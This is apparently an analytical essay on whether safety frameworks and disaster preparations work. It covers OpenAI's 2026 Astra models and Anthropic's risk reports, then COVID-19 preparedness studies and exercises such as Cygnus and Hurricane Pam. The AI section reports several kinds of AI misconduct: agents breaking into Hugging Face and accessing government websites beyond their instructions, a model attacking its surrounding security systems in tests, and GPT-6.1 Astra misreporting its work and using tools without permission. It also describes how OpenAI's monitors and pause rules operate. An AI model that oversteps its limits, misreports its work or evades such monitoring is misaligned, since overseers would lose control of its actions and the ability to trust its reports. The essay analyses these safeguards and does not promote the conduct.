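OpenAI faced a more demanding case under its framework on the evening of 6 August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can do either of two things. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

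On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI made a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox as soon as the browser opened a file, and ran commands on the computer underneath.

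OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. So if Astra was Critical, OpenAI needed the safeguards immediately, and some were not ready. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

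The framework made OpenAI stop and build those protections, which is closer to how a rule works. If it had worked purely as preparation, OpenAI would have built them before the model needed them. The company had described the framework on 7 August as a guide for spotting new capabilities and planning what to do about them, but in this case much of the planning seems to have ended before the protections were built.

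The protections against misuse were further along. OpenAI had strengthened them with each launch since February, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's most advanced public model at the time. Classifiers were meant to catch the requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give defenders wider access later.

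### Separating the threshold from the incident

OpenAI's new controls on models in training are harder to credit to the framework, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, in an incident that didn't involve Astra. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the break-in had prompted the company to pause much of its model development for two weeks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives enough detail to roughly separate the two causes. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the work case by case to decide what could safely resume. It also added monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which models of Sol's level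 or above used tools. When it found that Astra might be Critical, it extended that monitoring to every other use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work on the model.

On this account, OpenAI adopted most of the new containment measures because of the incident and widened them because of the threshold. Before July, it had monitored the work it considered riskiest but not all training and use with tools, even though it had had a framework for more than two and a half years. Preparing for a model that helps an attacker had evidently not led OpenAI to prepare as thoroughly for a model that misbehaves in its own research environment. The company more or less conceded this when it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

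The monitoring uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. This default adds to response capacity because the person on duty doesn't need to persuade colleagues before stopping a training run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used by the work it covers, and a company would be unlikely to commit that much to a safeguard merely for show.

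OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, when the new requirements were in place. It then reported that Astra behaved better than Sol in tests based on the Hugging Face incident. The tests tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the tests around a failure it already knew about and had worked hard to correct, so Astra's result is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. Within a month, the company was withholding the next version of Astra because of some of these other kinds of misbehaviour.

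### Risk reports and Anthropic's research threshold

A company can prepare for a threshold in time only if it knows roughly how close the threshold is. Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to help with this, but according to METR, the August 2026 report was misleading about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that the August report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold.

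The two statements cover slightly different things. METR's estimate is for tasks with clear specifications, and progress on those may be faster than on the vaguer parts of research. Anthropic's threshold also counts acceleration that the company only expects, and Anthropic relied partly on that in its announcement. So METR's figure doesn't prove that Anthropic should have declared the threshold met in August. But Anthropic had very little warning, because it reported too little acceleration to meet the threshold in August and declared it met in November.

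He expected Risk Reports to be more honest than the old assessments because Anthropic no longer had to pause if a report reached an unwelcome conclusion. But the August report came after that change and still understated the acceleration, which may simply have been hard to measure. Removing the pause requirement also leaves other reasons for playing down bad news, such as embarrassment or a sincere belief that things are under control.

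The reports' fixed schedule adds to the problem. Up to six months can pass between reports, and if progress has doubled in speed, six months now brings as much progress as a year did before. A schedule that seemed frequent when Anthropic wrote it may be too slow when the reports are most needed.

The episode shows that outside review can work, since METR found the problem within about three months. But METR needed Anthropic's private data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be a good reason, but the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's word for much of the assessment, and that other companies and governments can't use the best evidence in their own preparations.

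Anthropic would probably have had to tell investors something about the pace of its research even without the policy. The policy gave it a specific threshold to report against, which is useful but much less significant than a new safeguard.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had designated Critical four weeks earlier. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company had planned to launch it in October. The new model was better at writing and at completing difficult tasks unaided. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services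 even when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI had a finished, more capable model and a launch date, but it gave up the launch because the model failed its tests. The standard functioned as a rule, which is difficult to explain if frameworks and similar standards are useful only because of the work they inspire.

The delay may not have come from a rule in the published framework, however. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds concern what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were in how it behaved. Jain's statement, carried by NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), referred to "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment", not to a capability threshold.

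The framework could still have had an indirect role. When OpenAI designated the first Astra Critical, it said that models with such abilities needed a very high standard of alignment, because a model that is good enough at hacking could do serious damage even without a malicious user. If GPT-6.1 Astra had the same abilities, which seems likely for a more capable successor, poor alignment would count as an inadequate safeguard under the framework.

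OpenAI also had separate tests for this. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which covers the first Astra under its release name, lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that a model has to pass before OpenAI's staff can use it. On the day the news broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practices it recommended.

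The most likely explanation is that OpenAI held the model back because of an internal alignment standard, which it had set so high partly because of Astra's Critical designation. This is an inference from OpenAI's public statements, and its internal records could show otherwise. Even under the Preparedness Framework, someone in charge would have had to choose to hold the model back, because OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with a board committee overseeing the decision.

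That choice is evidence about k, the chance in the earlier calculation that a company will keep a good goal voluntarily. It is one case in which a company followed a safety standard to its own disadvantage, apparently when nobody outside could compel it to. The size of that disadvantage is debatable. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so it went without an improved model for at most about seven weeks. The case would be stronger evidence if the company had been years from a replacement or had seen a rival about to take its customers.

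If the explanation above is right, someone who judged the framework by its published text would have missed the standard that stopped the model. That standard worked partly because OpenAI had prepared. It already had tests for honesty and for staying within a task, along with results from the previous model, so it could tell that the new one had got worse.

### Law, reputation, customers and staff

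One way to judge what a framework contributed is to ask why a company acted when it did. The clearest example is ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025 without a public disaster to react to and before it had compelling evidence that the risk was high. A general wish to look responsible could have led the company to build some protection eventually, but the threshold explains why it activated this protection at that time. The extra monitoring of Astra also followed directly from a finding under OpenAI's framework. The two-week training pause, however, followed an incident and would probably have happened with or without a framework.

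Legal duties are increasingly a rival explanation for why companies have safeguards. These duties began only after Anthropic had activated ASL-3, although companies could see them coming. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to show how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so it overlaps considerably with OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, which contains the Critical threshold. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework goes further than current law in some situations and, unlike the legal document, doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model. As the law covers more of the same risks, it will be harder to tell whether a company keeps a safeguard because of the law or because of its voluntary framework.

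Politicians were also pressing for a slowdown. TechSpot pointed out that Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies that the Senate might act if they didn't slow down, little more than a week before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August. But the training pause and the first finding about Astra both seem to have come before his warning, so it explains the announcement better than the decisions behind it. It is easier to suspect that outside pressure influenced the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed it a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, and about a week after pausing training of its most advanced models because agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI therefore had strong reasons not to release a model that was worse at staying within its instructions.

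Reputation doesn't always push companies in the same direction. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced its slowdown days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need one. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. OpenAI could present its caution as responsible, while Anthropic could present carrying on as proof that its safeguards worked.

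Customers have mixed interests too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work and slow, pause or stop it, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A company that cared only about pleasing its customers would have wanted fewer of these interruptions, so customer demand explains such safeguards poorly. It explains the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra much better. Customers don't want to pay for an assistant that misreports what it has done, and OpenAI might have withheld a product with that fault even if it had never written a safety standard.

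Staff are the hardest of these causes to separate from the frameworks. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that led the company to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's researchers chose to work on the classifiers. Karnofsky says that policies like Anthropic's work mostly because some people at the company take them seriously. Anthropic's policy made its researchers' work easier, but a company that copied it without staff who cared about it would probably have gained very little.

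## Did pandemic plans and exercises improve the response to COVID-19?

AI companies have had only a few emergencies to test their preparations in. Governments had spent many years writing pandemic plans before COVID-19, and nearly all of them then had to deal with the same virus within a few months, which makes it possible to compare their results. Researchers disagree about whether the countries that looked ready did better, and two studies reached opposite answers from largely the same data.

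### The countries that looked most prepared

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan detected a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. The American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced it. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick and following international norms. A sixth category, the "risk environment", covered broader conditions such as how effective a government is and how much the public trusts it.

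The average country scored about 40. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The UK ranked first for rapid response.

*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared these scores with outcomes in 36 mostly wealthy countries as of 15 May 2020. It ranked each country on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, and averaged the four ranks. Countries rated as better prepared tended to do worse. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, where 1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no relationship, and −1 exactly opposite rankings.

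| Country | Overall rank on the Index | Rank for rapid response | Deaths per million by 15 May 2020 | Tests per thousand people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 260 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1 | 495 | 25 |
| South Korea | 9 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 21 | 4 | 46 |

*Countries counted tests in different ways, so the last column is only a rough guide.*

One explanation is that the Index relied on published information. Its experts did not consult the officials who would have to manage an emergency, and Abbey and colleagues thought this could hide serious weaknesses. But their own comparison was rough too, because some of the recovery figures, which made up a quarter of each country's result, are plainly wrong. New Zealand's is 124%, and the UK's is 0.45%, which would mean that almost nobody there had recovered.

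May 2020 was also very early to judge. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the UK and the major EU countries for longer. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person.

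### Trust mattered more than preparedness scores

A much more careful study in *The Lancet* still found no benefit from preparedness. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covered 177 countries up to the end of September 2021. It used estimates from the US-based Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation that correct for unrecorded infections and deaths, and looked separately at how many people caught the virus and how many of those died.

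The researchers first removed the differences they could attribute to background conditions such as age, climate, altitude and income. They then checked whether the remaining differences were related to any of 28 things a government might influence. Neither the Index nor the World Health Organization's own assessment of preparedness was meaningfully related to infections or to deaths among the infected.

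Infection rates did tend to be lower in countries where people trusted their government, and lower still where they trusted each other. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to Denmark's level everywhere would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40%. It is far from certain that trust was the cause, because countries where people distrust each other also tend to have more corruption and inequality. Even with trust included, the study left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained.

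### Why counting deaths differently changes the answer

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reported in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* that prepared countries did have fewer deaths. They studied 183 countries during 2020 and 2021 and tried to correct two errors in the early comparisons.

The first error comes from counting only reported deaths. Countries with good laboratories and death records report a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths, so better preparation can make a country's toll look worse. The researchers instead used excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would have been normal for the period.

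The second error comes from age. Old people are far more likely to die of COVID-19, and the countries that score well on the Index tend to be rich and to have older populations. To allow for this, the researchers took American death rates at each age and calculated how many deaths those rates would produce in each country's population. They then divided the country's actual excess deaths by that expected number:

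mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ (sum over all age groups of the American death rate × the number of people in the group)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each have 10 million people. In the older country, 20% are over 65, and in the younger one, 5% are. The reference death rate is 10 per thousand for people over 65 and 0.5 per thousand for everyone else. At these rates, the expected number of deaths is 24,000 in the older country and 9,750 in the younger one.

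Suppose the older country has 18,000 excess deaths and records them all, while the younger country has 15,000 and records only 5,000. The older country seems to have done more than three times as badly if we compare reported deaths, but only slightly worse if we compare excess deaths. Its age-adjusted ratio is 0.75 and the younger country's is 1.54, so the older country did about twice as well after accounting for age.

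Adjusting for age had a similar effect on the real data. Before the adjustment, the Index had a weak positive correlation of 0.11 with excess deaths, so better-prepared countries looked slightly worse, if anything. After it, the correlation was −0.39. When the researchers also adjusted for income, each additional five points on the Index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower. The population-weighted average ratio was 1.79.

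*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares countries' preparedness scores with their COVID-19 deaths 300 days after each country's first reported case. A 10% higher score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. After correcting for missing records, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after also adjusting for age, with 10% fewer. Even this last association was barely distinguishable from no effect.

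### Why the disagreement remains

Bollyky and colleagues had already corrected for age and missing deaths, so these corrections can't explain why their result differs from Ledesma's. Part of the reason may be how the two studies treated income, since richer countries tend to score higher on the Index. Ledesma and colleagues put income and preparedness into the same calculation. Bollyky and colleagues first removed whatever income could account for and then looked for an effect of preparedness, which credits income with anything the two have in common. If income and preparedness had a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure) and nothing else mattered, the second method's estimate would be only 64% of the true effect of preparedness, because 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

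The *Lancet* study also tested infections and deaths among the infected separately, so it could have missed a modest benefit spread across both.

But Ledesma's result is fragile. When the researchers replaced the institute's estimates of excess deaths with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link with the overall Index disappeared. They argue that the alternative estimates rely more heavily on reported deaths, which may be true, but the finding still depends on which model is used to estimate unrecorded deaths, and the gaps are largest in countries with poor records. The income-adjusted result for the overall Index also missed the strict significance threshold that the study had set because it was testing 57 relationships, although the confidence interval excluded zero. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, as the GHS Index website acknowledges,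 so they were helping to evaluate their employer's product.

Boyd, Baker and Wilson suggest in *The Global Health Security Index* that islands are another reason for the confusion. Many islands kept the virus out by closing their borders, however good or bad their health systems were. The researchers found no relationship between index scores and deaths among islands. Elsewhere, higher scores went with fewer deaths, even after they controlled for income and corruption. They estimate that a mainland country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. They counted the UK as an island although, unlike New Zealand, it didn't use its geography to keep the virus out.

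Both Ledesma and Boyd found that the risk environment had the strongest relationship with survival. In Ledesma's study, it was the only category still linked to survival after the change of data. This fits the *Lancet* finding about trust fairly well, and suggests that a country benefits most from a working government that people will listen to. It is much weaker evidence on whether a written plan or a rehearsal adds anything, a question better answered by looking at what particular governments rehearsed.

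### Cygnus and the flu plan

Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, wrote in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It treated the spread of the virus as inevitable and concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead.

Exercise Cygnus tested the country's readiness for a flu pandemic over three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health services, six prisons and elsewhere. They worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The scenario opened in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

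The report on the exercise concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and it listed 22 detailed lessons. Organisations had made their plans separately, and participants relied on their memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of the plans. Hospitals and social care could not expand enough to meet the demand. Hospitals intended to free up beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed much more support to take them.

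Saying that the UK planned for "the wrong pandemic" slightly understates the problem. Exercise Cygnus rehearsed an influenza pandemic, which the UK had planned for, and showed that the country wasn't ready for that either.

Ministers reacted at first. In February 2017, a sub-committee of the National Security Council agreed to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to examine more radical ways to control transmission. Any of these could have been useful in 2020. But the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which the sub-committee set up to do the work, left all three out of its plan. The sub-committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

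Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry he had found the board's existence reassuring. By June 2020, the UK government had completed only eight of the 22 lessons. Officials had drafted emergency legislation and done some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths, but had not done the planning to expand health and social care. Scotland had completed 14 by the time the virus arrived, though its unfinished items included fitting protective masks properly and expanding social care.

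### Alice, the exercise about a coronavirus

The UK had also held an exercise on a coronavirus. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, health officials in London took part in Exercise Alice, which concerned MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), a disease much deadlier than COVID-19 but harder to catch. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The officials discussed whether isolation should be compulsory or voluntary for those contacts, and whether to use hotels. They also asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak in 2015.

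They came up with 12 actions, including developing a test for MERS with a plan to produce it on a larger scale, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary self-isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone. Officials partly completed some, but they did not write the paper on South Korea or finish planning for quarantine. In September 2020 the department admitted that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

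Few people outside central government could have noticed that the work was unfinished. The Local Government Association, whose members would have had to support people in quarantine, did not learn until the autumn of 2022 that Alice had taken place. Its chief executive said knowing about the exercise would have changed local planning.

Neither exercise tested how to contain a large outbreak, and this omission was as damaging as the gaps within each exercise. Cygnus dealt with a huge outbreak that nobody tried to stop, and Alice with a small one that officials hoped to contain. Hallett found that nobody at the Department of Health or Public Health England, the agency responsible for infectious diseases, put the two together and asked how the UK might contain a new disease that was spreading on a large scale. No exercise in any of the four nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing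 or a lockdown.

Some of the warnings dated from June 2003. Exercise Shipshape, held after the UK's first case of SARS (another coronavirus disease), had drawn attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. Hallett thinks officials had come to treat the exercises as an end in themselves, concentrating on holding them and writing reports.

### What happened in Britain in 2020

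When COVID-19 arrived, the government effectively abandoned its 2011 strategy. Public Health England had designed its testing and tracing for outbreaks of a few hundred cases at most, and officials had to build a national system from scratch. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who gave evidence to the inquiry, described lockdown as improvised, with no guidelines for when to start one or what it should achieve. According to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, Jeremy Hunt, health secretary during both exercises, said that learning from other countries might have allowed the UK to avoid its first lockdown.

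Nobody can test that claim, and some of the criticism benefits from hindsight. Two expert witnesses told the inquiry that it would have been unreasonable to expect full readiness for an unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agreed. But her main criticism doesn't depend on officials having predicted COVID-19, because contact tracing, isolation and spare laboratory capacity would be useful against many diseases. Officials had been reading about all three measures since 2003.

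In 2018 and 2019, the UK government moved staff from pandemic work to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which delayed the follow-up to Cygnus in all four nations. But Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could move to other work. It also understood supply chains better and had larger stocks of critical medicines.

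Dowden had an interest in defending the decision. Hallett also points out that the work on Cygnus would have missed its 2018 deadline even without Yellowhammer. Still, the people and medicines that the government had acquired for a different emergency were useful in the pandemic, while the flu strategy, which was written for a pandemic, was of little use.

### Crimson Contagion

The United States held its large exercise, Crimson Contagion, much closer to the pandemic. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) organised it as a series of events from January to August 2019. A presentation by the City of Chicago (2019) lists two tabletop exercises, a seminar for federal agencies and, from 13 to 16 August, a functional exercise, in which officials carry out their emergency roles without moving real patients or equipment. Local, state and federal bodies and private companies took part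 in the functional exercise.

In the scenario, tourists spread a new strain of flu that began in China. According to a summary of the October 2019 draft report in Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the simulated outbreak made 110 million Americans ill, put 7.7 million in hospital and killed 586,000. The draft found that the federal government didn't have enough money to respond to a severe flu pandemic. Participants were unsure which agency was responsible for what, and HHS had trouble giving hospitals accurate and relevant information.

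According to the same summary, Crimson Contagion began 47 days after the first American case in its scenario, in the seventh week, as Cygnus had. Officials in both countries therefore rehearsed a disaster that was already out of control and skipped the weeks when they might have prevented it, which were the weeks that mattered most in 2020. Ledesma and colleagues blame the poor American result partly on early rules that delayed testing, and also on states pursuing different strategies and on mixed messages to the public. Crimson Contagion had clearly shown the confusion between agencies, but it could hardly reveal a failure to test early because its scenario began so late.

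HuffPost, relaying a report in *The New York Times*, said that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. It had little time to do so. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19. Even an energetic government could not have rebuilt its stockpiles or changed its laws between August and January, though it could have settled who was in charge. The UK had more than three years to act, so the American case is weaker evidence than the British one that governments ignore the lessons of exercises.

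### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had a real outbreak to learn from. In May 2015, a traveller returned from the Middle East with MERS, and the disease spread through hospitals and clinics. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people.

The country then spent money on fixing the weaknesses that the outbreak had exposed. Hallett reports that it created spare hospital beds for isolating patients, including rooms with ventilators and kidney dialysis, and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. These are examples of safeguard building. British officials had asked about the same outbreak during Exercise Alice but failed to write the paper on it.

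In South Korea, about two dozen disease experts also held a tabletop exercise on an unknown coronavirus on 17 December 2019. According to a March 2020 Reuters report, the scenario involved a family who develop pneumonia after a trip to China and infect colleagues and medical staff. The team worked out how to identify the virus and test for it, and used those methods when the first suspected patient appeared on 20 January.

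The exercise was well timed, and its scenario was close to what happened. It also began with the first patients rather than in the seventh week, so participants had to work on finding the disease. If cases double every four days, a health service that starts tracing two weeks late faces about 11 times as many cases. Preparation that saved even a few days at the start could therefore have made a large difference.

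By mid-May 2020, South Korea had carried out about 14 tests per thousand people, fewer than the UK or the United States, but it had about five deaths per million while they had hundreds. South Korea seems to have done better because it tested early, when there were few enough cases for staff to find and isolate most of the people who might be infected.

However, the December exercise doesn't deserve much of the credit for the whole response. A few dozen experts could choose a testing method in a day or two, but they couldn't have built a laboratory network in the month before the virus arrived. The exercise was useful because South Korea already had the laboratories and people who knew how to use them. If British scientists had held the same exercise on the same day, they would still have had nowhere to process large numbers of tests.

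South Korea's officials and public had also been through a frightening outbreak less than five years earlier, and that alone may have made people take the new virus seriously. Taiwan, which had learned from SARS, also expanded testing quickly and restricted travel early. New Zealand did about as well in the first months without having had a comparable outbreak before, mainly by acting fast and controlling its borders. A country could do well without having rehearsed for a coronavirus, so South Korea's success doesn't show that the exercise was necessary.

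### Exercise Pegasus

The UK's next large exercise, Pegasus, corrected some of the faults of Cygnus by including the early weeks of an outbreak, which Cygnus had skipped, and by using a disease other than flu. It involved all four nations and thousands of participants. According to a ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2025), the scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. The three main exercise days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, dealt in turn with the emergence of the disease, containing it and limiting the damage.

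The UK government used early findings from Pegasus in a new strategy, which the Department of Health and Social Care published on 25 March 2026 to replace the 2011 flu strategy (Association of Directors of Public Health, *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published*, 2026). According to the trade magazine National Health Executive, its promises include a draft bill with legal options for different kinds of disease, better services for mass testing and contact tracing, and larger stocks of laboratory chemicals and equipment. These match the gaps that exercises had been finding since 2003. But the government says the strategy is not "a plan for responding to a pandemic", and the strategy does not set out who would do what.

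Hallett recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and a plan of action within six. Live participation in Pegasus ended on 5 November 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Disease Control*, 2025). In January 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the final phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and that the full report would follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Local services and care providers would therefore wait about a year for the full findings on the first three phases. That is sooner than with Alice, which many of them learned about after the pandemic, but much later than Hallett recommended.

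### Did the exercises help?

The exercises were good at finding problems, though that is not the only purpose of an exercise. Cygnus exposed the weakness of social care more than three years before COVID-19, Alice showed the need for testing and a quarantine plan, and Crimson Contagion exposed confusion between federal agencies.

It is much harder to show that plans and exercises saved lives. Ledesma and colleagues separately tested the Index's score for exercising response plans. Higher scores were associated with slightly fewer deaths, but the uncertainty range included no benefit and even a small harm. The link was only slightly clearer for having emergency plans. The scores may also be too crude to detect an effect, because two countries can both hold exercises while only one acts on the results. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* questions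 whether predicting deaths is a fair test of such scores. It quotes an international panel that wanted measures of preparedness to reflect how institutions perform under real stress, including where decision-making may fail.

Reviews that pool many health exercises can test more directly what participants learn. For COVID-19, the best evidence that an exercise improved a national response comes from South Korea, and it rests largely on participants' recollections. The December rehearsal plausibly saved South Korean officials time. It is more certain that they had laboratories and isolation beds ready, because the government had paid for them after MERS. British officials knew from Exercise Alice that they might need both, but in January 2020 England had only eight specialist beds for patients with dangerous airborne diseases.

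## Did disaster plans and drills save lives?

The pandemic studies compared whole countries, which makes it hard to tell which part of a country's preparation helped. This is easier to tell from local disasters. In New Orleans in 2005, on the coast of Japan in 2011 and in Manchester in 2017, people had prepared well for one part of an emergency and badly for another, sometimes in places within a mile of each other.

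### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, more than 300 officials spent eight days working through an imaginary disaster in New Orleans, Hurricane Pam. Pam was a slow-moving category 3 hurricane, on a scale that goes up to 5. Researchers at Louisiana State University had designed it to flood the entire city, most of which lies below sea level. In the scenario, more than 60,000 people died and at least 200,000 still needed to get out after the storm had passed. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina broke the levees and flooded most of New Orleans. Two days before Katrina arrived, officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) were already using the Pam scenario to estimate the damage.

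In the *Hurricane Pam* chapter of its 2006 report on Katrina, a Senate committee concluded that the Pam exercise had improved the response but that officials had acted on far too little of it. A House committee reached a similar view in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), though the two committees disagreed about which successes to credit to Pam.

Organisers normally write a plan and then hold an exercise to test it. Louisiana had asked FEMA for money in 2000, but when it came in 2004, the planners had only six weeks to prepare, so they decided to hold the exercise first and write the plan from it. FEMA also found their proposal too expensive, so they dropped six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm. Officials said other studies and plans already covered evacuation.

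### Drivers and people without cars

Evacuation by car worked well before Katrina. About a million people left greater New Orleans, and traffic jams lasted two or three hours at most. Louisiana used "contraflow", in which every lane of a motorway runs in the same direction, for 25 hours. When the state ended contraflow on the evening before landfall, no cars were waiting.

State transport officials told the House committee that the Hurricane Pam exercise had greatly improved the evacuation plan. The Senate committee, in *Pre-Storm Evacuations*, instead credited Hurricane Ivan, which threatened the city two months later. During Ivan, Louisiana tried contraflow (opening inbound highway lanes to outbound traffic) for the first time and did it badly. Parishes (Louisiana's counties) disagreed about who should leave first, drivers sat in jams for 12 to 15 hours, and some nursing-home residents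 died on the road.

The Senate's explanation is more convincing. The planners had dropped evacuation before landfall from Pam, and the new plan dealt with the faults that Ivan had exposed. The governor ordered the state police and the transport department to fix them. They brought in traffic engineers, parish leaders and police from the towns where the jams had formed. By April 2005, 13 parishes had signed an agreement that required the city and its largest suburb to let the more exposed parishes to the south evacuate first. The state then handed out more than 1.5 million copies of an evacuation guide.

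No such plan existed for people without cars. According to the city's emergency plan, about 100,000 New Orleans residents had no transport of their own, and FEMA had published a similar figure in 2002. The city had started on two solutions. One was a scheme for churches to match members without cars to members with them, but it still had no meeting points or destinations when Katrina came. The other was a set of agreements for buses and trains. The emergency director who had opened those talks retired in 2004, and his job stayed vacant for months. The city's health director took over on his own initiative and drafted agreements, but the head of homeland security never finalised them.

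In July 2005, a follow-up workshop to Pam considered how to move people out after a flood. Participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall. At 50 people per bus, the buses could have carried 30,000 at a time. But participants reported that planning for "the buses and the people" was less than 10% done. New Orleans had reserved buses but didn't have enough qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the rest, and the contractor delivered a draft transport plan to FEMA two days before Katrina.

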